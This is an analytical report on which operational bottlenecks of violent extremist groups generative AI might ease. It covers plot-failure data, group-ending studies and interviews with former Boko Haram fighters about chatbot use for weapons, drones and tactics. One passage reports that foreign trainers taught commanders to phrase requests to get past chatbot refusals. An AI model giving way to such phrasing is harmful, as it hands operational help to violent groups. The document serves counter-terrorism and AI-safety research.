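# Which Bottlenecks of Violent Extremist Organizations AI Could Relieve

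## Groups, bottlenecks and what counts as help from AI

A violent extremist organization is a group that uses or prepares violence against people for ideological ends. The term covers both Boko Haram, which has fought the Nigerian state for well over a decade, and four friends planning a single attack. Public discussion of such groups tends to focus on recruitment and propaganda, but terrorism researchers have also long studied shortages of people with technical skill, disobedient members, informers and weapons that fail. These problems reduce a group's operational capacity, meaning its ability to prepare and carry out violence, as distinct from publicising it or recruiting for it. A group's bottleneck is the constraint that currently limits what it can do, and easing other constraints helps the group little.

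Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound and computer code on request, affects nearly all of these constraints to some degree. How much this matters depends on which constraint it eases, for whom, and compared with what.

### Four kinds of actor

An insurgent army contests territory and may have thousands of members. It can tax, train people in camps and keep specialists at work for years. As in any large organization under fire, commanders cannot watch everyone, and supplies and fighters go missing. A clandestine network, such as the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland, hides among civilians. Its members have to communicate to act together, and every message or meeting gives the police another chance to find them. A small cell has fewer people who might betray it, but only the skills those few people have. A lone actor, who plans and carries out an attack without direction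 from a group, has no subordinates to control and no comrades who might become informers, but also has no teacher and nobody to check the work.

The same AI tool can help an isolated individual more than an army that already has an experienced weapons specialist to advise it. Groups used to advise such individuals remotely through "virtual planners", people in conflict zones who contacted sympathisers over social media and tried to move them to attack. Rueben Dass, of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, described these planners to the German broadcaster DW in *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026). He thinks lone actors now turn to chatbots for some of that support, though he would not say that AI has replaced the human planners.

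Which kind of actor matters most varies by country. American intelligence agencies rank lone attackers as the likeliest terrorist threat on US soil, according to news coverage collected in Counter Extremism Project's *Eye on Extremism* (2026). In north-east Nigeria, the threat is an army. These kinds of actor also overlap. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, Center for Strategic and International Studies, July 2026) points out that many individuals and small cells in the United States have dense online networks but no formal organization.

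### What counts as uplift

AI tools now go beyond chatbots that answer one question at a time. RSIS's *When AI Agents Recruit* describes agents that can plan, use digital tools, split a job into parts and coordinate sub-agents over several stages. Byman and Subrahmanian report that advanced models increasingly outperform highly trained people in narrow scientific tasks, such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures.

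Who runs the model also matters. A closed model runs under its developer's control, so the developer can monitor, restrict or end its use. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer, and nobody can recall it. Open-weight models are still less capable than the best closed ones. British and American government evaluators found that Kimi K3, a large open-weight Chinese model released in July 2026, reached step 17 of a 32-step test cyberattack on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. *Guardrails Under Test* (Combating Terrorism Center, July 2026), by Adam Hadley, director of the monitoring organization Tech Against Terrorism, reports these results.

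Hadley also defines uplift as the margin between what a person could assemble from ordinary public sources and what the model supplies. A confident wrong answer therefore provides no uplift. The comparison has to be wider for groups, because a search engine is rarely their only alternative. A definition that suits all four kinds of actor is what a person or group can do with AI beyond what they could have done with the other means available to them. Those means include manuals and, above all, human trainers, who can watch a pupil make mistakes and pass on tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice and that instructions do not fully convey. The same answer may therefore help a teenager with no contacts a good deal but hardly help a veteran organization.

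The information chatbots provide was largely on the internet already. This is a standing objection to the idea that they help extremists, but they can help in ways other than supplying new information. Staff of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested four common chatbots in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the information they obtained "wasn't new", but that the chatbots put it together within hours rather than weeks or months. Saving time is a kind of uplift, though its value depends on whether lack of time was holding the user back. Hadley's other reply is that a chatbot, unlike a manual, can correct a misunderstanding, refine an idea and encourage its user over weeks. In DW's report he describes this as the difference between a manual and a coach.

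Much of the confusion in this debate comes from failing to distinguish between a model giving an answer, a person getting real help from it, and an attack becoming more likely or more deadly.

The GAO's result concerns answers, and Hadley further distinguishes the answers a model could supply from those it does supply. The model's capability limits what it could supply, and its safeguards (the measures that make it refuse harmful requests, or let its provider detect and block misuse) determine how much of that reaches the user.

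Evidence about how people use chatbots comes from actual cases. In *Tell me how to make a bomb*, published by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague in October 2026, Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova examined twelve violent plots that chatbots had supported. Such cases show that plotters turn to chatbots, but it is hard to tell from them what the same people would have managed without one.

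There is much less evidence about attacks themselves. Dass expects many more attacks that involve AI in some way, but does not expect AI to produce a lot more attacks, or more "successful" ones. This distinction should be used more often, because chatbots have become ordinary tools, and the number of plots with chat logs in evidence would rise even if AI changed none of their outcomes.

The most careful attempt to link a model's answers to actual harm comes from computer security. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) call tests of a model's capability an "imperfect proxy" for risk. They calculate risk from four quantities: how many actors attempt a kind of attack, how often each one tries in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. They estimate each quantity first for a world with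 little or no AI use and then for one where AI is used. From the comparison they distinguish three kinds of uplift: a better chance of success per attempt (efficacy), more attempts (volume), and the ability to attack larger or better defended victims (target). They found that the AI systems of the time raised total risk in seven of nine scenarios. The inputs are judgements by experts and by language models simulating experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. The division of risk into four quantities is more applicable to physical violence than the estimates themselves are.

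### How constraints combine

The chance that an attempt succeeds is itself made of parts, and there are two simple ways to put them together.

When an attempt has to pass every stage in a chain, the chances of passing each stage multiply, so the overall chance can be very small even if no single stage is impassable. The political scientist John Mueller applies this reasoning to nuclear terrorism in *The Atomic Terrorist* (2008). He lists a series of independent barriers, including getting the material, recruiting specialists and keeping the whole project secret for a long time, and concludes that the likelihood of getting past them all is "vanishingly small".

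In a weakest-link model, the stage with the least capacity determines how many attacks a group can carry out. This model suits cases where each stage sets a rate. A group with enough recruits for twenty attacks a year but enough skilled people for only two will carry out two, and better recruitment won't raise that number.

As an invented example, suppose an attack has four stages, and the chance of passing each is 0.9 for finding willing people, 0.8 for planning, 0.3 for getting a weapon to work and 0.5 for staying undetected to the end. In a chain, the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.108. Under a weakest link, it is the lowest of the four, 0.3.

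| What changes | Chain | Weakest link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.108 | 0.3 |
| Recruitment becomes perfect (0.9 to 1.0) | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| The weapon stage doubles (0.3 to 0.6) | 0.216 | 0.5 |
| The weapon stage doubles, but staying undetected falls (0.5 to 0.4) | 0.173 | 0.4 |
| Recruitment becomes perfect, but staying undetected falls (0.5 to 0.4) | 0.096 | 0.3 |

Perfecting recruitment would raise the group's overall chance of success by about a ninth, while doubling the chance of success at the weapon stage would double it. Improving a stage that succeeds with probability *p* can multiply the overall chance by at most 1/*p*, which in this example is 1.11 for recruitment and 3.33 for the weapon. A tool may therefore give very impressive help with a stage that was already going well and still barely change the group's overall chance of success.

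The last two rows include the risk that using AI leaves records with a provider or on a device. If those records make detection more likely, the group loses part of the gain. In this example, a group that got real help at its bottleneck would still be better off, at 0.173, while one that used AI only to perfect its recruitment would be worse off than before.

Unlike the chain, the weakest-link column shows the bottleneck moving. Once the weapon stage reaches 0.6, staying undetected is the worst stage, at 0.5, and further help with weapons gains nothing. Both models require finding the bottleneck before estimating AI's effect on it.

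Both models are crude. Stages are seldom independent, since people who are careless about one thing are often careless about others, and a single tool may change the odds at several stages. Errors also compound. If each of four estimates is a fifth too low, their product is less than half the true value. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), multiplying the stages for one type of cyberattack gave a success chance of 0.084, while another method of estimating the same quantity gave 0.60. The paper leaves this sevenfold gap as an open question. Chain models are more useful for identifying where help would matter than for estimating how likely an attack is.

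The number of steps also affects who benefits. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson model biological risk as a chain of steps attempted by a few powerful actors and a great many weak ones. When there are many steps, the likeliest perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the likelier perpetrators. Invented numbers can illustrate this. Suppose a powerful actor has a 90 percent chance of passing each step, a weak one has a 50 percent chance, and there are a hundred weak actors for every powerful one. Over ten steps, the expected number of successes is about 0.35 for the powerful actor and 0.1 for the hundred weak ones combined. Over three steps, the figures are 0.73 and 12.5. Making a step certain to succeed has the same effect as removing it, so a technology that made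 enough steps trivial would shift the danger towards people who now mostly fail.

### Where analysts disagree

Some researchers argue that AI mainly makes terrorists more efficient rather than giving them new capabilities. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin make this argument in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (Combating Terrorism Center, May 2026). Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, criticize a "technological determinism" that treats extremists as quick and skilled adopters of any new technology.

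Others answer that AI already gives groups operational help. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) bases this claim on interviews with former Boko Haram members.

Another view is that the rare catastrophic case should matter most. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that bioterrorism has been rare so far mostly because of technological limits, which AI might lift.

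The first two views conflict less than they appear to. Doubling the weapon stage in the example is only an efficiency gain, but it doubles the number of successes. The two camps disagree about which stages AI improves in practice and by how much, which is an empirical question. The catastrophic view rests on the last of Murray and colleagues' four quantities, the damage per attack. An event ten thousand times rarer than an ordinary attack still accounts for more expected deaths if it kills a hundred thousand times as many people. Hadley objects that this reasoning has drawn money and attention away from harm that is already happening. Evidence from the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2026) suggests that regulation also emphasizes catastrophic risks. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control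 and harmful manipulation among its systemic risks, but does not separately mention terrorist use.

Byman and Subrahmanian's own view is closest to the efficiency camp's. They expect the effects of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", and strongest for smaller actors, who will be able to do things that once took a larger organization. They argue that most groups are conservative because failure can destroy them, experiments expose them to surveillance, and the old methods work. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. AI lets less-trained people do some of what used to need an expert, but it does not supply trust, coordination, money or experience. They therefore predict a "modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors" and no great rise in sophisticated attacks. They still think small probabilities of catastrophe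 justify vigilance, and they expect states to gain from AI as well.

This judgement is based on history and individual cases, without measurement. The chain model gives some reason to believe the part about smaller actors, since those with the lowest chances at each stage have the most room to improve. Hadley also thinks the gap between small and large organizations is narrowing, and goes further by calling this a structural change. But Murray and colleagues did not find that AI consistently helped weak attackers more than strong ones in their cyber scenarios. Large groups can also assign staff to learn a tool, which a lone actor cannot do. Boko Haram, the group with the best documented operational use of AI, is large. Its leaders have set up dedicated AI teams and restrict access to trusted, trained operators, according to the summary of Juelich's research in Small Wars Journal's *Is AI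 Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026).

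## How militant groups end and why their plots fail

Long before generative AI, researchers were collecting data on what happened to terrorist groups and the attacks they planned. That data is the best available guide to what has held these groups back.

### How groups end

The most influential data on endings come from *How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki 2008), a study from RAND, an American research institute. Jones and Libicki traced 648 groups that existed at some time between 1968 and 2006. In 2006, 244 were still active. Another 136 had splintered, meaning the group had dissolved but its members carried on fighting in other groups. The remaining 268 had ended for good, and Jones and Libicki assigned each of them one main cause.

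| Main cause | Groups | Share of the 268 | Share with splintering included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turn to non-violent politics | 114 | 43% | 28% |
| Police and intelligence work | 107 | 40% | 26% |
| Victory | 27 | 10% | 7% |
| Military force | 20 | 7% | 5% |
| Splintering | 136 | – | 34% |

Jones and Libicki leave splintering out of their headline figures because the terrorism continues after a group splinters. But splintering should be counted when studying what holds an organization together, and including it makes it the most common way groups end.

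"Politics" is a broad category. It includes both the FMLN, a guerrilla army that signed a peace accord with the government of El Salvador in 1992, and a French left-wing group that briefly used terrorism to protest against the war in Afghanistan and then stopped. It also overlaps with policing, since the risk of arrest can persuade members to give up violence even when the police cannot catch their leaders. Groups with narrow demands, such as a change of policy, were more likely to end through politics than groups that wanted to remake society.

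How a group ended depended a good deal on its size. Nearly two-thirds of the groups had fewer than 100 members. Police work was effective against groups of up to 1,000 but almost never ended larger ones. Groups with more than 10,000 members won more than a quarter of the time, while those with fewer than 1,000 rarely won. Peak size alone explained 32 percent of the variation in outcomes, and adding ideology, goals, national income and political freedom raised that only to 34 percent.

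Jones and Libicki point out that a group may be large because it has lasted and so had more years to recruit. Membership also reflects both the labour a group can call on and the support it has. Software might replace some of the labour, but it would not give a small group the support of a large one.

Audrey Kurth Cronin, who wrote *How Terrorism Ends* (2009), distrusts tallies that give a single reason for each group's end. In an article for the Combating Terrorism Center, Cronin describes six pathways: loss of the leader, negotiation, success, failure, repression, and reorientation towards crime or full-scale war. A group can follow several of them, as the Provisional IRA did. A group fails when it collapses from within, through feuds or leaders losing control of operations, or when it loses popular support, often after an attack that repels its own sympathizers. About 5 percent of groups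 achieved their aims by their own standards, and about 18 percent negotiated at all.

These figures look much lower than RAND's, mostly because the denominators differ. Cronin's percentages are shares of the whole sample, 457 organizations according to The National's review of *How Terrorism Ends*. Of all 648 groups in the RAND data, 18 percent ended through politics and 4 percent through victory. The match on politics is partly coincidence, since Cronin counts groups that talked to a government and RAND counts groups that gave up violence, with or without talks. Both studies find that victory is rare.

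### Whether terrorism achieves its aims

The political scientist Max Abrahms tested more directly whether terrorism achieves its political aims, at a time when many scholars thought it an effective way to coerce governments. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, Abrahms (2006) identified 42 policy objectives from the stated aims of the 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organizations since 2001, and compared them with what happened. The groups had achieved three, or 7 percent. Hezbollah drove international peacekeepers and later Israeli forces out of southern Lebanon, and the Tamil Tigers won control of part of Sri Lanka. The scoring was generous, because Abrahms counted partial successes as successes and credited terrorism with all of them, whatever else had contributed.

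All three successes were among the eight objectives that concerned territory. None of the 22 attempts to destroy a state or change its political system worked. Abrahms puts more weight on the choice of victims. The groups that succeeded mostly attacked military and diplomatic targets, while groups that mainly attacked civilians achieved none of their objectives. Abrahms suggests that people under attack judge a group's aims by the harm it does. They conclude that the group wants to destroy their society, even if its demand is modest, and see no point in conceding anything.

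A list of groups active after 2001 should be biased towards failure, because it leaves out those that had already won and stopped fighting, such as the African National Congress. RAND's sample includes the ANC and still contains few victories.

The replies to Abrahms mostly accept that terrorism rarely works but dispute that it never does. Rose and Murphy (2007), in *Does Terrorism Ever Work?*, offered the Madrid train bombings of March 2004 as an exception. The bombs killed 191 people, voters removed the government three days later, and its successor withdrew Spanish troops from Iraq. In a response printed with their letter, Abrahms objected that the polls had been close to a tie before the attack. He also argued that voters were punishing the government mainly for blaming the Basque group ETA, though nobody can know how they would have voted without the bombings.

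Better contrary evidence comes from Israel. *Does Terrorism Work?* (Gould and Klor, 2010) compared localities with different exposure to attacks between 1988 and 2006. Local attacks made Israelis more willing to give up territory, but beyond a certain level of violence the effect reversed. This finding is about public opinion and doesn't show that attacks won concessions.

Terrorists may fail mainly because they are weak, not because of their tactics. Peter Krause, another political scientist, has made a similar argument, using membership to measure strength. Abrahms (2013) replied that several studies had controlled for membership, age and outside support and had still found that terrorism lowered a group's chances of winning concessions. One way to separate the effects of weakness and tactics is to compare rebels who use terrorism with rebels who don't, as Fortna (2015) did for civil wars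 in *Do Terrorists Win?*. Fortna concluded that the disadvantages of terrorism "generally outweigh its advantages", as Defense One (2015) reported. Whichever explanation is right, groups also use violence to win supporters and outdo rivals, as Krause notes, and they may count that as success even if no government gives way.

### How long groups last

The often repeated claim that 90 percent of terrorist groups end within a year comes from a 1992 encyclopedia article by the political scientist David Rapoport, who wrote "perhaps as many as 90 percent" before any global dataset existed. In the 2004 edition, Rapoport applied the estimate only to left-wing groups, but most people who cited it did not notice.

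*Do 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year?* (Phillips 2017) checked the 90 percent claim against eight global datasets. The share of groups that did not survive their first year ranged from 25 to 74 percent across the datasets and averaged 52 percent. The claim about left-wing groups did not hold up either, though they were somewhat more fragile than ethnic or religious groups.

The range is so wide because researchers disagree about what counts as a group. The three datasets with the highest death rates draw on the Global Terrorism Database and list more than 2,000 names each, probably including some aliases and some cells of larger groups. Three shorter lists, of about 600 groups each, probably miss small groups that vanished quickly. Excluding these shorter lists raises the average death rate to 68 percent. Roughly half to two-thirds of groups die in their first year, but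 nobody knows the figure more exactly.

Size and partners both help militant groups survive. In *What explains the survival of terrorist groups?* (2016), Phillips found group size among the factors that recur across ten quantitative studies. In *Terrorist Group Cooperation and Longevity* (2014), Phillips found that groups that cooperated with others lasted longer, especially in capable and less democratic states, where operating is hardest. The number of partners mattered more than who they were.

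### Why plots fail

A group can survive for years even when most of its plans do not succeed. Researchers distinguish foiled plots, which someone else stopped, from failed plots, those that went wrong because the attackers made mistakes or changed their minds.

In *The Plots that Failed* (2011), Erik Dahl of the US Naval Postgraduate School collected 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets at home and abroad between 1987 and October 2010. Police, intelligence services or other outsiders stopped 128 of them before an attempt. Another 15 reached an attempt and failed, the plotters called off nine, and for 24 the cause was unclear. Of the 89 plots that outsiders stopped inside the United States, 66 involved human intelligence, meaning informants, undercover officers or tips from the public. Intercepted communications played a part in 11 and chance encounters such as traffic stops in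 eight, though a plot could be counted in more than one category. Dahl argues that most plots are stopped because somebody tells the authorities what the plotters are doing, rather than because analysts "connect the dots", as they are usually accused of failing to do after an attack.

Dahl later worked with Martha Crenshaw and Margaret Wilson on a dataset that includes successful attacks. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), published by START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, covers 121 plots between 1993 and 2017. One plot could have several outcomes, for instance if one bomb went off and the police found another.

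| Outcome | Plots |
| --- | --- |
| Foiled only | 83 |
| Foiled and failed | 7 |
| Failed only | 6 |
| Partly successful, partly foiled | 7 |
| Partly successful, partly failed | 1 |
| Partly successful, foiled and failed | 2 |
| Wholly successful | 15 |

The main means of disruption was surveillance in 36 percent of foiled plots, an informant in 29 percent, and tips from the community or family in 17 percent. The plotters tended to give themselves away early. Of the 114 plots whose stage of discovery is known, 61 were discovered when somebody first communicated an intention to attack, and only 13 were discovered while the plotters were trying to acquire the means.

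Nobody intervened in 22 of the 121 plots. Six of those 22 failed outright and one failed in part, so roughly three in ten went wrong through the plotters' own doing. This is a fairer measure of incompetence than six failures out of all 121 plots, because when the police stop a plot at the talking stage, nobody can tell whether its weapon would have worked. The sample is tiny, and some of the plotters may have changed their minds rather than blundered. Still, technical failure looks like a second barrier, which early detection mostly hides.

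People acting alone succeeded more often. START classed 14 percent of plots as the work of true lone actors, who had not even met like-minded people face to face. Of the plots by true or possible lone actors, 63 percent had some success, compared with about a fifth of all plots. Simpler methods may explain part of this difference, since bombings were more common among foiled plots and armed assaults, which are simpler, were more common among successful ones.

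### What the counts miss

The datasets can only include plots that somebody noticed. *Countering Terrorism*, by Crenshaw and Gary LaFree, calls the attacks that the public hears about the tip of the iceberg, but researchers miss some plots too. Two friends who plan an attack, cannot get a weapon and lose interest will not appear in any court record. Counting such cases would raise the number of failed plots, perhaps by a lot. The true success rate for lone actors must also be lower than 63 percent, because the data include every lone plotter who attacks but miss those who give up without telling anybody.

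Dahl acknowledges that a study of unsuccessful plots cannot show whether informants were equally common around successful ones, which leaves it unclear whether informants caused the failures. *American jihadi terrorism* (2016) compares unsuccessful and successful plots, and notes that few studies had done so. The datasets also categorize plots differently. Dahl's sample includes right-wing plots (about a quarter of the total), while START's includes only jihadist ones, and START names one main means of disruption where Dahl allows several. These differences may explain why human sources lead by so much in the earlier study and surveillance leads in the later one.

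Twelve of the foiled plots that START records as discovered at the stage of first intent still ran to the final step. In most of these, undercover officers supplied inert weapons and waited for the suspect to use them. Critics call some such operations entrapment. They are also poor evidence about bottlenecks, because when the FBI supplies the bomb, we can't learn whether the plotter could have built or bought one.

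Some supposed plots involved little or no planning for an attack. The Lackawanna Six, a group of Yemeni-Americans from near Buffalo who had been to an al-Qaeda training camp, were not planning an attack when the FBI arrested them in 2002, although President Bush presented the case as a success. Dahl also cites an analysis of federal cases against people labelled international terrorists in the five years after the 9/11 attacks, which found that only about one in five cases led to a conviction. If many foiled plots would never have led to attacks, the number of foiled plots overstates how many attacks the police have stopped.

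The evidence on plots is also overwhelmingly Western. START's wider project adds 314 jihadist plots in allied countries, and Jordan's *Analysis of Jihadi Terrorism Incidents in Western Europe, 2001–2010* (2012) covers 85 incidents, again in rich states with capable police. Dahl left out Iraq and Afghanistan. This evidence does not show that tips and informants stop three-quarters of an insurgent army's operations in a region where the state barely has police. The data on how groups end are global but thinner before 1998, because the database behind the RAND study recorded only international incidents until then.

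### Political, organizational and technical limits

Militant groups fail to win mostly for political reasons. Whether a government concedes depends on what the group wants and how the public interprets its violence, and better planning or weapons would not make an ideological demand more acceptable. AI could affect this only indirectly, by influencing public opinion. But failing to win has not made groups stop. The 28 groups in Abrahms's sample had been active since 1978 on average and had achieved almost none of their policy goals. A tool that helped a group survive or kill more people would therefore matter even if it did not help the group win.

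Splintering, indiscipline and exposure are organizational limits that come from having members. The political scientist Jacob Shapiro traces many of them to the conflict between controlling members and staying hidden. Failures in execution, such as a device that does not go off, are technical limits. AI could in principle affect both kinds directly.

The bottleneck depends on the actor. A small cell in a well-policed country usually gets caught because its members talk to other people, so technical help would gain it little unless the same tool also reduced the number of people they had to talk to. For a lone actor who confides in nobody, detection is already a weaker barrier, and lack of skill probably matters more. Police almost never destroy insurgent armies. About half of those that ended did so through a settlement, and a quarter won. Their main limits are how well they can fight, how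 far they can control their own fighters, and what the government is prepared to offer.

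## Technical skill and the uptake of new tools

How well a group fights depends heavily on the few members who can do technical work, such as repairing a captured weapon they have never seen before or building a bomb that works. Because groups cannot advertise for such people, they recruit through friends, relatives and fellow believers, and they tend to get people they trust rather than people with the skills they need. They also lose specialists to arrests, air strikes and accidents.

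### Why degrees and manuals are not enough

In *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), the social scientists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that about 45 percent of the jihadists whose university subject they could identify had studied engineering, far more than the share of engineers in the population would predict. They think that groups recruiting engineers for their skills explains little of this. Left-wing militants also built bombs, and hardly any of them were engineers. Gambetta and Hertog put more weight on the frustration of ambitious graduates who could not find suitable work, and on a preference for order and certainty.

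An engineering degree does not provide weapons training. In June 2007, a hospital doctor and an engineer working towards a doctorate tried to set off car bombs in London and attacked Glasgow airport the next day. The London bombs did not go off, and the Glasgow attack killed only the engineer.

In *Beyond the Internet* (2010), the political scientist Michael Kenney distinguishes *techne*, abstract technical knowledge that people can write down and send anywhere, from *mētis*, practical knowledge that people gain by doing something repeatedly in particular surroundings. Websites and online manuals spread techne well but mētis badly, so Kenney thought that analysts who worried about the number of manuals online were overestimating what the manuals' readers could do. Mētis is close to what other researchers call tacit knowledge, but Kenney's term adds that the skill is local. For example, learning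 to fight in the mountains of Afghanistan does not teach someone how to live unnoticed in a European city.

Finding a skilled person does not solve the problem for a whole organization. *Aptitude for Destruction* (2005), a two-volume RAND study by Brian Jackson and colleagues, examined how five groups learned, including the Provisional IRA, Hezbollah and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with its own scientists. Jackson and colleagues divide learning into four processes: acquiring knowledge, interpreting it, distributing it to the members who need it, and storing it so that it survives the loss of whoever brought it in. They also stress absorptive capacity, a term from management research for the prior knowledge people need in order to judge new information on a subject and use it. A chatbot clearly speeds up acquiring information, but its effect on the other three processes depends much more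 on the group.

Sophisticated tactics usually spread through face-to-face training between allied groups, the American think tank CFR notes in writing about the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), the Boko Haram faction aligned with the Islamic State. One ISWAP weapons factory looked complex enough that outside advisers had probably helped, and their advice could have spared the group years of trial and error. Fighters who leave a war can take such skills with them, which is why *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) treats conflict zones as a source of capability for terrorists elsewhere. The paper also notes that a lack of knowledge has rarely been the only thing holding groups back.

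### Why sceptics expected slow uptake

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin argue that AI mainly makes terrorists more efficient, and they base their case on affordance theory. The psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordance" for what an environment makes possible for an animal. A tree, for example, can provide food, a refuge or a lookout post. Applied to technology, the theory distinguishes a tool's features from what a particular user can do with it, which may not be what its designers intended. The Provisional IRA, for instance, used a cheap gadget made for motorists in its bombs. Users can also be wrong about what a tool offers, which is known as a false affordance. A chatbot that gives confident but mistaken instructions is a good example.

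Glazzard and his co-authors use nineteen criteria, grouped under three headings, to judge which tools attackers take up. The criteria come from two earlier lists, one by the criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman and the other by Audrey Kurth Cronin.

| Heading | Clarke and Newman (2007) | Cronin (2020) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | multi-purpose, removable, reliable | multi-use, transportable, concealable, mature, customizable |
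| Availability | obtainable, undetectable, uncomplicated, safe | commercially available, accessible, cheap, simple to use |
| Effect | destructive, enjoyable | effective |

Nobody has tested either list empirically, as the three acknowledge. Chatbots do well on availability because they cost little and are easy to use, but only where people can get online. In 2025, just 13 percent of people in Chad and fewer than 20 percent in Mozambique used the internet, and both countries face serious terrorist threats. On capability, Glazzard and his co-authors accept that AI speeds up research and planning, but they see this as better use of information that was already online. They found little evidence that chatbots' answers lead to new methods of attack.

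They also point to a history of false alarms. Fear that groups like al-Qaeda would get weapons of mass destruction helped justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In 2009 President Obama warned of terrorist attacks by computer, yet researchers still cannot confidently attribute a single destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organization. Meanwhile, attackers turned to knives and vehicles. Terrorists have adopted new means of communication early, from nineteenth-century newspapers to social media, but they have preferred weapons that were cheap and easy to get.

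Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, found that terrorists' uptake of AI was "largely ad hoc and experimental" and slower than that of organized criminals, who were already using AI for large-scale fraud. Wells thought a lack of skill or money was unlikely to be holding terrorists back, because many AI tools are free and intuitive. Rigid hierarchy was not a convincing reason either, since old, hierarchical criminal organizations had adopted AI. Ideology may explain part of the gap. Wells also suggested that militants in the worst affected regions may be doing well enough with their existing methods.

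Most outside observers agreed at the time. In June 2025 an article for GNET described African groups' use of AI as emerging, "with little sophistication". Adam Hadley told The Guardian that terrorists were using AI to speed up what they already did (repeated in ADF Magazine, 2026). In an unpublished 2026 paper cited by Glazzard et al., the jihadism scholar Thomas Hegghammer observed that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI and thought they had no operational need for it.

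### What former Boko Haram members described

On 10 July 2026, two months after the sceptics' article, Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published *God has helped us, and so will AI*. The study draws on 57 face-to-face interviews in north-east Nigeria with 27 former members of Boko Haram, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees came from both ISWAP and its rival faction, JAS, and, according to ADF Magazine, included mid-level commanders and technical specialists. Juelich, who had been working on Boko Haram for almost a decade, told France 24 in *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that getting people to talk about the subject still took a lot of trust-building.

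Press accounts give conflicting dates for the interviews, and some seem to have confused the interview dates with the period the interviewees described. Juelich dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026. According to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, the interviews cover AI use from 2023 to the first half of 2025, mostly in 2024.

Interviewees said the group had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek before, during and after operations. They described asking about logistics, operational security, battlefield tactics, explosives and weapons maintenance, and reviewing failed attacks to work out what had gone wrong. Some reported more powerful bombs. Others said the group had learned from AI to send smaller, better coordinated units, and one former fighter contrasted this with an earlier assault in which 60 of 200 men had died.

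Boko Haram takes much of its equipment from the Nigerian army and often doesn't know how to use or repair it. Juelich explained in a podcast discussion (Byman, Bacon and Juelich (2026), *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence*) that commanders used to contact people in the Islamic State's network and wait for an answer or for a trainer to travel to the camp, but now they ask a chatbot. The group could already get this help, so the chatbot mostly saves time. That can still matter a good deal in a war, because the group can't use a captured weapon until someone learns how to operate it.

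Armed drones come closer to a new capability because they were new to ISWAP, though already common in other wars. The group had long experimented with them, with help from the internet and foreign advisers. Interviewees told Juelich that chatbots then supplied the specific answers that let the group master the technique.

In an interview with the news agency AFP, carried by eNCA as *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, Juelich said she thinks chatbots add step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions to what the internet and experienced commanders already provide. In Kenney's terms this is still techne, but it is fitted to the user's own problem in a way a manual cannot be.

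### Learning to use AI from other people

Boko Haram learned to use chatbots from visiting trainers. Former ISWAP members described repeated sessions with foreign operatives between 2023 and 2025, including one for 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The trainers brought laptops, set up accounts, showed commanders how to phrase requests and get past refusals, and continued to help remotely. Former JAS members said their faction had received training through different jihadist contacts. Juelich concludes that knowledge of AI spreads through the same channels as skill with weapons and drones.

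ASIS International reports that the AI teams both factions set up had between five and 20 people. CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI* says they included bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers. The RAND study's idea of absorptive capacity would predict this, since a bomb-maker can ask useful questions about explosives and notice wrong answers better than a novice can. Wells had doubted that a lack of skill was slowing terrorists down, but Juelich says that Boko Haram sees its shortage of people proficient with AI as its main limitation. A chatbot may be easy to use for ordinary questions, but training may still help when the questions are hard or the model refuses them.

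Islamic State operatives may well have trained other affiliates too, as Juelich's report suggests, but the interviews cover only Nigeria, and the claim about other affiliates is inferred from how the network usually shares skills.

### The motorcycle exercise

The best evidence about advice and practice comes from a failed ISWAP attack. Trenches around an army base had stopped fighters on motorcycles. Some of the fighters had seen motorcycles jump in a film, and commanders asked a chatbot how to do it. The fighters then practised. Eighteen reportedly died in training and eight mastered the jump. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1624* (2026) and The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* both take these figures from Juelich's report. If nobody else took part, 69 percent of the riders died.

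An explanation of a jump is techne, and the riders had to practice without an experienced stunt rider who could have shown them what to do or stopped them from making mistakes. Some of the group's fighters died in the training, but it still worked from the commanders' point of view. A former member said that "the next time we attacked, we could jump". The same might have happened without a chatbot, and nobody can say whether the AI's advice made the training more or less deadly than unaided practice.

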